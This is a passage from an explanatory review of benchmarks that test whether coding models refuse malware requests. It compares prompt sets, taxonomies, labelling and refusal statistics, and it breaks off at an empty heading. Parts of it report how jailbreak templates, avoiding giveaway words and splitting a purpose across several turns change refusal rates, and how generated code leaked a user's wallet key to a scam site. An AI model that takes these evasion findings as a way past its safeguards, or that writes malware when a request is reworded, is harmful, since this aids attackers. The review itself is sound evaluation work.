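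*Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answered requests for remote-access tools close to half the time, among the highest rates for any type of request. The prompts described an illicit use, but the paper suggests that the tools' many legitimate uses may have made models less likely to refuse.

Filing such requests differently can change the published rates a good deal, and even change which category the model looks weaker in, when its responses are the same. Suppose a model refuses 9 of 10 exploit requests, 5 of 10 requests for covert remote-access tools, and 36 of 40 other malware requests. If the labeller files the remote-access tools under RCE, the refusal rates are 70% for RCE and 90% for malware. If the labeller files them under malware, the rates are 90% for RCE and 82% for malware.

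A simple rule would be to use RCE for requests about getting code to run on the victim's machine and malware for requests about what the code does once it is there. Some requests would need both labels, such as a request for a worm, which breaks into machines and then copies itself to others.

### Where published taxonomies put RCE

Test sets and guardrail taxonomies seldom give RCE its own top-level heading. Young and Moody's review lists the categories of RMCBench, ASTRA and MOCHA (a test set that includes malicious requests split over several turns of conversation). Two guardrail papers, *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) and Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents guardrail models for agents, also give taxonomies. None of the five has a top-level heading for RCE, so a labeller would have to put an exploit request under another heading.

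| Test or taxonomy | Closest category for an exploit request |
|---|---|
| CyberSecEval 1 | Execution |
| RMCBench | Vulnerability exploitation, or network attacks |
| MOCHA | Backdoor, or remote-access trojan |
| ASTRA | Backdoors and remote control |
| *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* | Hacking, which also includes phishing and malware |
| *SingGuard-NSFA* | Malicious code and cyberattack |

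The guide *Generative AI Models* lists RCE separately, but uses the term for a flaw in an application. Its "RCE Attacks" category is therefore not the same as RMCBench's "vulnerability exploitation", because the first is a problem for application designers and the second is a problem for refusal training.

Merging test sets does not settle what counts as remote code execution (RCE). Young and Moody kept the original category names in their prompt bank, which covers 27 malware categories. None of the eight largest groups is RCE, and two of them, "Network Attacks" (138 prompts) and "Network attacks" (75 prompts), differ only in capitalization.

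*SingGuard-NSFA* comes closest to separating the situations. It puts exploit development under malicious code, destructive use of an agent's tools under dangerous operations, and requests like those in CIRCLE under resource abuse. Its guardrail models check one user request or one model response at a time, so its taxonomy leaves out risks that can't be detected from a single piece of text, such as poor sandboxing. The taxonomy covers only 8 of the 17 threats to agents listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Such a guardrail model may catch a request for an exploit, but it can't detect whether the application behind it will run whatever code it receives.

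## How are the test prompts written and organised?

Testers have to turn a heading such as "malware" into specific requests, and two teams working under the same heading can write prompts that a model refuses at very different rates.

Most teams follow roughly the same steps. They choose a threat and divide it into categories. They write or collect initial requests, called seed prompts. They make variants of the seeds, remove duplicates and record what a model should do with each prompt. Then they publish the set, usually with results for a few models.

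Suppose a team starts with one seed prompt that asks for a keylogger, then adds a version that avoids the word, a version that supplies half the program and asks for the rest, and a version for a different operating system. A model that recognises keyloggers will probably refuse all four prompts, so they provide less information than four unrelated prompts would. But if the team keeps only one, it can't find out whether the wording matters. The team therefore has to decide which differences the test should measure before it removes duplicates.

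*GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of guardrail models, takes its risk categories from written policies, whereas teams usually make up their own. A program collected more than 150 policy documents, and GPT-4o helped condense them into over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training wrote examples that broke a given rule, and further prompting produced safe examples on the same topics. Readers can look up the rule behind a label, but the label is only right if the model that wrote the example followed its instructions.

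GuardSet-X also shows that a guardrail's score can depend heavily on how a team groups its test prompts. Its cybersecurity domain covers malware, phishing and misuse of code interpreters, while a separate code domain includes insecure programming and biased software. LlamaGuard 3 (8B), a guardrail model from Meta, caught 69.8% of the unsafe examples in the cybersecurity domain and 7.5% of those in the code domain. Merging the two into one "code safety" category could produce almost any figure in between, depending on the share of examples from each.

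### Seeds and templates

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 473 prompts for testing whether models resist requests for malicious code. A language model drafted the descriptions behind its seeds, so Young and Moody are only partly right when they describe the set in their review as hand-written seeds combined with templates.

The researchers searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, for "malware" and "malicious code". They kept 392 repositories (project folders) that at least 200 users had starred. ChatGPT-3.5 summarised what the code did. Two of the researchers then removed irrelevant summaries, reworded the others and kept only one description of each malicious function. This left 182 requests for code.

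They sorted these requests by whether each contained a word from a list of 83 giveaway terms, such as "virus" or "attack". Eighty did and 102 did not. To make harder prompts, they drew 100 pairs at random from the 7,956 possible combinations of the 102 requests with 78 jailbreak templates from a public website. The remaining 191 prompts supply malicious code from the same repositories. The model has to fill in a missing piece of the code in 100 of them and translate the program into another programming language in the other 91.

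In 2024, eleven models refused an average of 28.71% of the prompts. They refused 40.36% of the 282 prompts that described the code and 11.52% of the 191 that asked them to complete or translate existing code. With equal numbers of each type, the overall rate would have been about 26%. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are all long out of date.

Chen and colleagues suggest that models pay less attention to safety when they have to work out what a piece of code does. That may be true, but the two groups of prompts also differ in how much help the user gets. Someone who asks for a completion already has most of the program, and the missing piece averaged 3.8 lines. A low refusal rate on these prompts shows that the models often failed to recognise or object to malware, but it is weaker evidence that they gave attackers much that they didn't already have.

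Templates let a tester change one feature of a request and keep the rest the same. RMCBench compares requests that contain giveaway words with requests that don't, but the team sorted the requests into these groups after removing duplicates, so the groups describe different programs. Models refused 60.80% of the requests with giveaway words and 28.43% of those without. Chen and colleagues conclude that replacing such words with a description makes malicious requests harder to resist, but some of the gap may exist because the programs in one group sounded more harmful. Writing each request both ways would have shown how much of the gap came from the wording.

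Jailbreak templates can also make a malicious request easier to recognise. On average, models refused more often with a template (36.18%) than without one (28.43%). DeepSeek-Coder-7B's refusal rate rose from 44% to 76%, while ChatGPT-3.5's fell from 23% to 4%. The templates came from a well-known website and many addressed ChatGPT by name, so the result depends partly on how each model reacts to that style.

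### Thousands of prompts from language models

Two people can edit a few hundred summaries, but not many thousands. Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos (2025) used language models for most of the writing in *CySecBench*, which contains 12,662 prompts, including 1,366 about malware.

An OpenAI model, o1-mini, produced 657 terms for cyber attacks when asked for an exhaustive list. The terms fell into ten groups, including network attacks, malware and attacks on hardware. GPT-3.5 Turbo was then asked to write 50 questions or instructions about each term, which would come to 32,850 prompts. Filtering probably removed more than half of them.

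The researchers first filtered out prompts containing words that suggested a harmless request, and they repeatedly extended and applied their lists of these words. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each remaining prompt was a request for help with something malicious. If it was, GPT-4o rewrote it more clearly and GPT-4o mini checked the new version.

The researchers wanted narrow requests because a judge will struggle to grade answers consistently if a prompt asks for any program that exploits any system. A language model can easily narrow a request by naming a protocol or programming language, and it can cover subjects that a small team might not think of. CySecBench has 1,184 prompts on hardware attacks, which most other sets barely cover.

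However, nobody read most of the prompts. Wahréus and colleagues checked 50 from each group and found that 29 of the 500 were harmless or nonsensical, for example because they treated flooding a server with traffic as a way of breaking into it. At that rate, the full set would contain around 730 such prompts, and a model loses marks for sensibly answering the harmless ones.

The filter may distort the results more than these errors do. A prompt stayed in the set only if GPT-4o mini twice classified it as malicious. This would tend to remove requests that hide their purpose well, which are the ones a model is most likely to answer. A high refusal rate on CySecBench could therefore be partly because the tested model flags the same kinds of requests as GPT-4o mini.

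All 30 of the example CySecBench prompts that Wahréus and colleagues print are questions, mostly beginning with "how" or "what", and many could be answered in prose, although the paper describes the prompts as tailored for soliciting malicious code. This is consistent with Young and Moody's prompt bank, where only 38% of the CySecBench prompts are labelled as requests for code.

The set is also less varied than its size implies, since it averages about 19 prompts per attack term. The smaller official samples need particular care because they take the first 50, 200 or 600 prompts in each group instead of a random selection. If the file lists prompts term by term, the first 50 may cover only a few attacks.

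### Requests taken from real malware

In *MCGMark*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2024) based the 406 prompts of their MCGTest set on programs that somebody had actually built. A model asked to list attacks would probably name the ones people write about most. The researchers made the set to test watermarking, which here means hiding a user's identity in the code a model writes, not to measure refusal.

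They found 21,959 repositories related to malicious code on GitHub. They kept the 93 that were relevant, had usable source code and had at least 200 stars, and took 395 pieces of malicious code from them. They also searched papers, news articles and technical forums for malware that people had produced with language models, and found 129 examples.

GPT-4 summarised the individual functions in this code. Two people then sorted the functions and removed any that were duplicates, unclear or harmless. Three people turned the remaining 406 into prompts. Each prompt gives a description and a function name, as ordinary programming tests do, so it also works with models that can only continue a text, not hold a conversation.

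Ning and colleagues report that 72 cards came from the known examples and 369 from the repositories. That makes 441, which is 35 more than their published total. Counting 35 functions twice because they appeared in both places would explain the difference, but they don't say that this happened.

Basing the prompts on existing malware helps avoid requests for programs that make no sense, but it also limits the set to what people publish. A criminal group's current tools are unlikely to have 200 stars on GitHub, whereas code written for teaching or research may well have them. Because the code is public, it may also be in a model's training data, which could make the request easier to recognise and to fulfil.

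Breaking programs into functions also produces prompts that are not clearly harmful. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, needs a function that encrypts a folder, and so does backup software. The sorters removed plainly harmless functions but had to use their judgement on borderline ones. A model that writes a borderline function on request may not have failed in a meaningful way.

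Five researchers worked on both MCGTest and RMCBench, and both teams searched GitHub for the same two phrases and required repositories to have at least 200 stars. Good results on both sets are therefore weaker evidence than good results on two sets from unrelated sources.

### Planning the coverage in advance

Keyword searches and lists of attack terms leave coverage partly to chance. *ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a knowledge graph, a map of concepts and the relations between them, to plan what its prompts cover.

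The team divides a subject into dimensions. For secure programming, these include the type of bug, the kind of program and the kind of task, such as writing new code or reorganising old code. Each prompt combines one value from each dimension, so the team can see which combinations it has tried. It uses six dimensions for secure programming and eight for security guidance, where the concern is that a model will reveal how to carry out an attack.

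Six dimensions with 20 values each would allow $20^6$, or 64 million, combinations. The team therefore grouped related values under broader headings, assuming that a model that fails on one prompt will probably fail on similar ones. People wrote the upper levels of these groupings by hand because language models produced too many or too few categories and sometimes left out important ones. A model filled in the lowest level, which was too large to list by hand.

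The researchers started with an even spread of prompts and gave them to a panel of language models and automatic code checkers. They then drew more prompts from areas where the panel's verdicts were conflicting or uncertain. This is an efficient way to find weaknesses, but it makes the failure rate hard to interpret. A model that fails on 40% of a set made up mostly of borderline cases might fail on far fewer of the requests people normally send.

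Xu and colleagues also argue that test requests should be ones a developer might plausibly make. They tried 17 published attacks, most of which set up an unrealistic situation such as a piece of fiction, and found that recent defences blocked them easily. This suggests that a test set full of such requests would soon stop showing differences between models. Unrealistic requests are still relevant, because attackers can use them too.

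The set the team released has 1,995 prompts. According to Young and Moody, it covers 41 families of techniques and is the only set in their review that gives a written reason why each request is malicious. This is an improvement because a reviewer who disagrees with a label can dispute the reason given for it.

The tested model is given only the request, not the written reason. Many of the ASTRA prompts claim a professional purpose, such as an authorised break-in exercise or a compliance audit. If only the written reason shows bad intent, a model fails the test for helping with what looks like a normal request from a security professional. A tester could check for this by showing people the requests alone and asking which ones they would refuse.

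### Innocent requests with dangerous answers

In November 2024 a user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token. The request was harmless, but the script ChatGPT wrote contained a scam site's address and sent the private key for the user's digital wallet there. The user lost about $2,500.

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models include malicious web addresses in code written for ordinary developer requests. The researchers found 28,570 pages that were still accessible from two databases of known scam sites. Language models read the text of each page and wrote programming tasks for which a developer might want the service the page claimed to offer. In separate runs, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote code for these tasks. The researchers extracted every web address from the code and checked it with three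 detection services, including Google Safe Browsing. They counted the code as malicious if any of the services flagged an address. Three of the researchers also read the prompts that had led to malicious code and voted on whether each was an ordinary developer request.

On average, 4.24% of the generated programs contained a malicious address. The team then kept the 1,377 prompts that had caused all four models to produce such an address and tried them on seven models released in 2025. Between 12.9% and 47.3% of the resulting programs contained one. Young and Moody report 1,559 prompts and a range of 12.7% to 43.8%, which differ from the figures in the version published in 2026.

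The team chose the 1,377 prompts because the older models had failed on every one of them, so the larger percentages for the 2025 models do not necessarily mean that those models were worse. For the same reason, the results do not imply that a tenth or a half of ordinary programming requests would end in a scam link. The 4.24% is closer to a general rate, though it still comes from tasks modelled on scam pages.

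Refusal is the wrong response to these prompts, so a tester has to inspect the output. The tester must count malicious addresses and also check that the model did the task, because a model that refused everything would produce no such addresses. In tests by Chen and colleagues, guardrail models reduced the risk only slightly, and a guardrail that reads only the request cannot catch the problem because the request contains nothing harmful. The team recommends checking the addresses after the model has written the code.

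With an outside check of this kind, the tester doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions, but a new scam site that no service has noticed would pass as harmless. The models in this study produced some scam addresses that were missing from the original databases, and the maintainers of one database later confirmed and added 62 of them.

### Thirteen test sets compared

Young and Moody searched five academic databases in May 2026 and followed up about 190 references from the papers they found. They each screened the titles and abstracts separately, then read the promising papers in full. They included a prompt set if its prompts were public or well described, it tested coding models or agents, and it measured refusal of requests for malicious software. They added ASTRA after its lead author emailed them. They compared the sets as published and did not run any models.

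Scam2Prompt may not meet Young and Moody's own rule for inclusion in their review, since its prompts do not request malicious software. The thirteen prompt sets in the review also include JAWS-Bench, which gives code agents either a written request or a partly finished malicious program. According to the original papers, language models helped generate AdvBench and CIRCLE, so the table below differs from the review, where Young and Moody call both handcrafted.

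| Test set | Prompts | Method |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 on many subjects | Language model, prompted with a few hand-written examples |
| CyberSecEval | 1,000 attack requests in version 1 | Templates and language models |
| RMCBench | 473 | Edited summaries of repositories, plus templates |
| RedCode | 160 malware requests and 4,050 execution tests | Written by hand, with a system for running the code |
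| MCGTest | 406 | Repositories and known cases |
| JailbreakBench | About 10 on malware, out of 100 | New prompts and prompts from older sets |
| CySecBench | 12,662 | Language models |
| MalwareBench | 3,520 from 320 seeds | Hand-written seeds and jailbreak templates |
| CIRCLE | 1,260 | Generated with a model's help, then reviewed by hand |
| MOCHA | Over 10,000 from 387 seeds | Language models |
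| ASTRA | 1,995 | Knowledge graph and language models |
| Scam2Prompt | 1,377 | Language models working from scam pages |
| JAWS-Bench | 464 | RMCBench prompts and unfinished programs |

Adding up the set sizes would overstate the number of distinct prompts, because some sizes count the same seed prompt several times and some sets reuse prompts from others. For example, JAWS-Bench reuses 182 prompts from RMCBench.

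The review classifies the sets by input form, number of turns and style of request. The input can be a description, existing code, a conversation, a task for an agent or a task for a code interpreter. A test can last for one message, several messages or an agent's whole run. Prompts can state their purpose openly, use a jailbreak, or either look harmless or split the purpose into innocent-looking parts. Ten of the thirteen sets use only single messages. Only MOCHA tests longer conversations, and RedCode and JAWS-Bench test agents.

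This vocabulary is useful, but the axes overlap because conversations and agents appear under both input form and number of turns. Classifying whole sets also hides differences within them. Young and Moody put RMCBench under direct requests, although 100 of its 473 prompts use jailbreak templates. They put CySecBench under jailbreaks, although its prompts are plain questions and instructions. Wahréus and colleagues applied a jailbreak to the CySecBench prompts in a separate experiment, and warn against testing new jailbreaks on prompts that already contain one. Recording the style of each prompt would be safer.

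The review's main finding is that none of the thirteen sets reports how well independent raters agreed on its refusal labels. If one study finds a refusal rate of 60% and another finds 65%, a reader can't tell whether the models behaved differently or the responses were judged differently. The RMCBench team did compare a sample of its automated judge's labels with the team's own, and the review itself mentions that experts annotated 300 responses for MalwareBench, so Young and Moody's claim that no set offers human labels for checking an automated judge is too strong.

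The reviewers also report that no set restricts who can download it, though their entry for MOCHA describes its release as gated. None of the sets has a published procedure for removing dangerous content, and five state no licence in the places the reviewers checked.

Young and Moody end with six recommendations for people who build new sets:

1. Publish the rules for including prompts before collecting any.
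2. Check the labels with a panel of judge models from different companies.
3. Report Fleiss' kappa with a 95% confidence interval.
4. Use a consistent list of malware categories. They propose one with 22, merged from the existing sets.
5. State the licence, the removal procedure and any limits on access.
6. Publish results for a group of models along with the prompts.

Publishing the rules first would probably help most with sets like CySecBench and Scam2Prompt, where the choice of prompts strongly affects the result. Teams would need to report observed agreement alongside kappa, because the expected label in a refusal test is often "refuse" for every prompt. A shared list of categories would make comparisons easier only if different teams put the same request in the same category.

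None of the six calls for human raters, even though the review treats their absence as a central weakness. Young and Moody offer the panel of models as a solution and cite their own prompt bank as an example, but no human checked that bank's labels either.

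## Why do these categories often have so few samples?

Most of the thirteen specialised sets hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, but a general safety test may include only about ten on malware. JailbreakBench, a benchmark for comparing jailbreaks and the defences against them, has 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies, so only about ten fall under "Malware/Hacking". The small number comes from the design of the test, not from a lack of malicious software to ask about.

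### One budget, many categories

A team that can produce $N$ prompts for $K$ categories has an average of $N/K$ per category. A test with ten equal categories therefore needs 1,000 prompts to include 100 about malware. Larger tests also take more runs. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one, so trying five jailbreaks on four models takes 4,000 runs, and a set ten times larger would take 40,000.

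If a team wrote many more prompts about malware than about anything else, malware would dominate the overall score. With 500 malware prompts and ten in each of nine other categories, malware would account for 85% of the total. Testers can avoid this by calculating a rate for each category and averaging the rates, so equal category sizes are convenient but not necessary.

Larger general tests don't always have more prompts per category. Young and Moody describe two such tests, SALAD-Bench, which has 21,000 questions, and AIR-Bench, which takes its categories from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. AIR-Bench has far more prompts than JailbreakBench but also far more categories, so it averages only 18 prompts in each. Specialised sets can also have few prompts per category when they divide malware into types.

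| Test set | Prompts | Categories | Average per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| MalwareBench (seeds) | 320 | 29 | 11 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 314 | 18 |
| RedCode (malware requests) | 160 | 8 | 20 |
| MOCHA (seeds) | 387 | 13 | 30 |
| ASTRA | 1,995 | 41 | 49 |
| CyberSecEval 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| SALAD-Bench | 21,000 | 65 | 323 |

MalwareBench's overall refusal rate is therefore much better supported than its rate for any one type of malware, which is based on about as many original requests as JailbreakBench's whole malware category.

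### Percentages without a count

Some reports give a percentage for malware without the number of prompts behind it. One example involves garak, an open-source scanner that sends known kinds of attack to a model, using groups of prompts called probes. One of its malware probes checks whether a system returns code when asked to write malware.

*LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, a documentation page for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, gives garak results for a sample chatbot. The chatbot withstood 50.2% of the malware attempts with no added protection, 92.2% with general safety instructions, 93.7% with controls on the conversation as well, and 100% with further checks on inputs and outputs. The page does not give the number of attempts. It describes the scans as "initial experiments", and the chatbot's model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, is long out of date. An updated NVIDIA page uses one of Meta's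 Llama models.

If the rate is the share of attempts that failed, rounded to one decimal place, a result of 50.2% requires at least 201 attempts. But a scanner can send the same prompt several times, so there may be fewer distinct prompts. Either 41 or 208 prompts, sent five times each, would fit all four results. The larger number is realistic because AccuKnox's *subprompts categories*, a help page from a security vendor, lists 48, 88, 56 and 16 prompts for garak's four malware probes, which add up to 208. The number may differ between versions of the scanner.

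### From 17,175 prompts to 1,554

A large collection of prompts can contain few of the kind a tester wants. The four collections behind the first version of Young and Moody's prompt bank contained 17,175 published prompts, and fewer than one in ten were included in the bank's set of executable-code requests.

| Step | Prompts removed | Prompts left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the published collections | | 17,175 |
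| Replace MalwareBench's jailbreaks with the original requests | 3,200 | 13,975 |
| Reduce CySecBench | 10,842 | 3,133 |
| Set aside knowledge requests | 1,515 | 1,618 |
| Check length and accompanying data | 64 | 1,554 |

Young and Moody left out MalwareBench's reworded versions, eleven for each request, because they would have complicated the comparison between code and knowledge.

The largest cut is harder to interpret because the paper explains it in two ways. According to the methods section, a filter kept only the CySecBench prompts that contained command words such as "write" or "develop", but according to the results section, the researchers merged clusters of paraphrases. If they merged paraphrases, about 86% of CySecBench was repetition, but if they used the filter, many of the removed prompts may have been distinct requests phrased as questions.

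The filter probably removed most of the prompts that were cut, since the paper describes it in detail and its account of the whole process is consistent with this. If so, the fall from 17,175 to 1,554 is good evidence that few published prompts meet a narrow definition, but weaker evidence that most are duplicates.

The final number may still overstate how many different requests the bank contains. The researchers removed exact duplicates within each collection, which would miss reworded requests and overlaps between collections. They also deliberately kept three exact duplicates from RMCBench. The bank's 27 malware categories average only about 58 prompts each.

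### The cost of labelling and running code

Most of the evidence on how much work labelling takes is indirect. MalwareBench's 3,520 prompts would produce more than 100,000 responses from the 29 models tested, and three experts labelled 300 responses to check the automated judge. JailbreakBench also has 300 human-labelled examples for checking its judge. In contrast, the five language models that labelled the first version of the prompt bank made 15,665 decisions. The programmed 0.3-second pauses between requests would add up to less than 80 minutes even if the models worked one after another. This difference helps explain why teams can publish thousands of prompts but have people check only a few hundred items.

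*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at Sangfor, a security company, needed 40 to 90 hours to prepare a guardrail model for each new threat and could handle three or four threats a month. The hours include labelling examples, retraining the model and inspecting its mistakes, usually several times. These figures show that supporting a new category in a product takes a lot of work, but they don't show how much work it would take to add one to a test.

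Running code in isolation takes further work, but RedCode shows that a test can do this and still be large. RedCode ran 4,050 risky tasks in containers and used scripts to check the results. Once a team has built the containers and scripts, each extra run takes little work. The count is also higher because the set includes versions of the same task in ordinary language and in code.

Malware is harder to test this way because a successful program may try to spread or destroy data. For its 160 malware requests, RedCode instead relies on VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malicious software. JAWS-Bench does check whether the code its agents produce will run, but it has only 464 test cases, possibly in part because of cost.

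### Publishing and reusing prompts

A team may release only some of the prompts it writes. MOCHA's public release has 200 prompts for validation and 200 for testing, but researchers must ask its developers for the other 10,084 prompts, which are for training. Young and Moody list its licence as non-commercial, which could keep companies from using even the public prompts.

The risk of misuse depends on what the set contains. A plain request for ransomware gives a criminal little, since anyone can write such a request. A partly finished malicious program or a jailbreak that works on current models is more useful. Young and Moody plan to give only approved researchers access to their prompt bank, and recommend that other teams consider similar limits for sets that elicit complete malicious programs. Most teams have published openly despite concerns about misuse, but a review of published sets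 can't show how many kept theirs private.

Unclear licences make it harder to combine small sets into a larger one. RMCBench and MalwareBench had no explicit licence at release, yet they supply 793 of the 1,554 executable-code requests in the prompt bank. Young and Moody include them under what they call a "research-use fair-use interpretation" and promise to remove prompts within thirty days if the original researchers object. If both teams objected, the bank would lose about half of those requests. Even stated licences can be confusing, since one of Young and Moody's papers lists CySecBench under the MIT licence and the other lists it under a Creative Commons licence.

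### Threats that seldom appear in real traffic

A company that builds a test from the requests its users actually send can't choose how many examples there will be. Sangfor did this for six threats that got past its guardrail model between April and June 2026. The smallest set, on dangerous safety advice, has 128 harmful cases, and the largest, on false claims about which country a territory belongs to, has 2,034. Ming and colleagues attribute the differences in size to how often each threat appeared.

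The study shows that rarity can make one category sixteen times smaller than another in the same product. None of its six threats is malware, so it doesn't measure how common malware requests are. But a bank's customer-service chatbot probably receives few requests for ransomware, so a test based on its traffic would contain few too.

How often a threat appears only partly explains the small samples. The harmful cases were ones the guardrail had let through, so a common threat that it usually caught would also have produced few samples. Sangfor's automatic search for new kinds of harmful content is another limit, because it sends a group of similar conversations to staff only once the group has at least 30 members. Customer complaints can still reveal rarer threats.

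The same study includes three sets based on published jailbreaks, with 500, 500 and 529 harmful cases. The nearly equal sizes suggest that the researchers could largely choose how many cases to include, which they could not do with real traffic.

### Which kinds of malware have enough prompts?

The shortage affects some kinds of attack much more than others. Young and Moody merged the categories from the thirteen sets into 22 and estimated how many prompts each set contributes to each category. Six categories appear in at least seven sets, while four have especially little coverage.

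| Category | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|
| Trojans, remote-access tools and backdoors | At least seven sets |
| Information theft | At least seven sets |
| Network attacks | At least seven sets |
| Spyware and keyloggers | At least seven sets |
| Ransomware and hidden cryptocurrency mining | At least seven sets |
| Phishing and stolen login details | At least seven sets |
| Hardware and side-channel attacks | About 400 prompts in CySecBench and 40 in ASTRA |
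| Attacks on connected devices | CySecBench, plus about 60 prompts in ASTRA |
| Supply-chain attacks | RedCode, plus about 60 prompts in ASTRA |
| Firmware exploits | About 50 prompts in ASTRA |

Firmware is the software built into a device. A side-channel attack uses physical traces such as timing to uncover secrets. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Young and Moody suggest that the well-covered categories are the easiest to find in public catalogues of attacks and to express in one request.

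The numbers in the map are rough because AdvBench, RedCode, CIRCLE and the malware part of JailbreakBench don't publish counts for each type of malware. The reviewers assumed the prompts were spread evenly across types and did not reread them to check where each belonged. At least one estimate also looks too low, because CySecBench has 1,184 prompts on hardware attacks, about three times the number in the map.

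Some of the well-covered categories may be less well covered than they look. Trojans, remote-access tools and backdoors share a row, so each has fewer samples than the row shows. The phishing row includes about 1,200 prompts from Scam2Prompt that can't be used to measure refusal. The broad pattern is still believable, because a category that appears in only one or two sets would have few samples under most ways of counting.

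Some gaps may be hard to fill with single written requests. Writing a firmware exploit usually requires a copy of the device's software and tools for examining it, and many side-channel attacks depend on how a particular processor behaves. Young and Moody suggest testing these through longer tasks, such as CyberSecEval 3's simulated ransomware attack on a Windows machine. These tasks take more work to build and run than a list of prompts, so they are likely to produce fewer cases.

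A tester can't tell from a written answer whether a firmware exploit would work, but can usually tell whether the model declined to help. This explains the shortage of capability tests better than the shortage of refusal tests. CySecBench's hardware prompts show that people can write requests for hardware attacks.

### Would generated prompts solve the problem?

These categories can have few samples although a language model can write thousands of prompts in a few hours. At Sangfor, an automated system generates about 4,000 training examples for each new threat in roughly five hours. Ming and colleagues still drew the harmful cases in their main tests from real traffic, even though generating them would have been much easier.

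Many generated prompts are variants of the same request, so the dataset grows faster than the information in it. *POLY-GUARD*, another version of the GuardSet-X paper from Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes a set of more than 100,000 examples based on over 1,000 safety rules. That averages about 100 per rule, but the number of distinct harmful requests per rule is probably much smaller, because the examples include harmless counterparts, the same kinds of content in several formats, and versions with added attacks.

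Sangfor's experiments give more direct evidence, though they concern training. The system kept the examples that its current guardrail model got wrong or was unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. The researchers compared results using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a guardrail misses harmful requests or flags harmless ones.

| Threat | Examples used | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | All 4,000 | 97.3 |
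| Help with gambling | 2,740 | 98.6 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | All 4,000 | 98.5 |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 2,235 | 98.4 |

About 30% to 45% of the generated examples therefore made no useful difference to training. Removing every easy example reduced the score to about 90 in both cases, so the easy examples had some value. A test also needs easy examples, because it has to show what a model handles reliably as well as where it fails.

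On MalwareBench, models refused an average of about 61% of the original requests and 40% of the jailbreak versions. The jailbreak versions revealed a weakness that the originals did not, but they covered only the same 320 pieces of malware.

Generating prompts improves coverage more when the team plans for subjects that earlier sets left out. According to Young and Moody, none of the other twelve sets had a separate firmware category, but ASTRA's planned coverage produced roughly 50 firmware prompts. Those prompts probably added more coverage than another thousand rewordings of a keylogger request would have.

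## How much can a small category show?

Ten malware prompts, about as many as JailbreakBench has, are too few to tell a very good model from a mediocre one that gets lucky. A model that refuses only 80% of such requests in the long run would still refuse all ten, and score 100%, about one time in nine, because $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$.

### Ten refusals out of ten

If a model's true refusal rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the probability of ten refusals is $p^{10}$. The exact 95% confidence interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, starts at the value of $p$ for which a result this good would occur only 2.5% of the time:

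$$p^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69.$$

By this arithmetic, ten refusals out of ten are compatible with any true refusal rate from 69% to 100%. The 95% confidence level means that, over many tests, at least 95% of the intervals built this way contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval is an approximation that usually gives a shorter range. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on $n$ prompts, with $z = 1.96$, it is

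$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

Nine refusals out of ten give $0.789 \pm 0.193$, or about 60% to 98%. The exact interval for the same result is wider, at about 55% to 99.7%. Both kinds shrink slowly as prompts are added (all figures are arithmetic):

| Prompts | All refused (exact interval) | 90% refused (Wilson interval) |
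|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% to 100% | 60% to 98% |
| 50 | 93% to 100% | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 83% to 94% |
| 500 | 99.3% to 100% | 87% to 92% |

Many evaluators use a simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. For nine out of ten, it gives an interval of 71% to 109%. For ten out of ten, the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%.

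The bootstrap has the same problem with a perfect score. It draws thousands of new samples, with replacement, from the observed results and measures how much the score varies. If all ten results are refusals, every new sample also consists of ten refusals and scores 100%, so the interval has zero width.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) wrongly describes bootstrap intervals as robust "even for accuracy values near 0 or 1". The study tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts. The mistake has little effect on the overall results, because the models' accuracies ranged from 38.0% to 85.3%. It would matter in the smaller categories, six of which have only ten prompts each.

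In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended standard errors based on the central limit theorem (CLT) and regarded the bootstrap as unnecessary for most tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and known true rates. Even with 100 questions, 95% CLT intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or simple Bayesian intervals instead.

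*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports further simulations for tests with fewer than 100 items. It also recommends Wilson intervals for a single pass rate and finds most bootstrap methods overconfident. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for a category of ten prompts, though that cutoff is partly a judgement call.

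Wilson intervals are less reliable when a test has few items and the true rate is high, as in a small refusal test on a good model. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), their coverage falls as low as 89% with 11 items and a true rate of 95%. The exact interval is wider but almost always reaches its nominal coverage, so it is probably the safer choice for a category this small.

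### How many refusals in a row?

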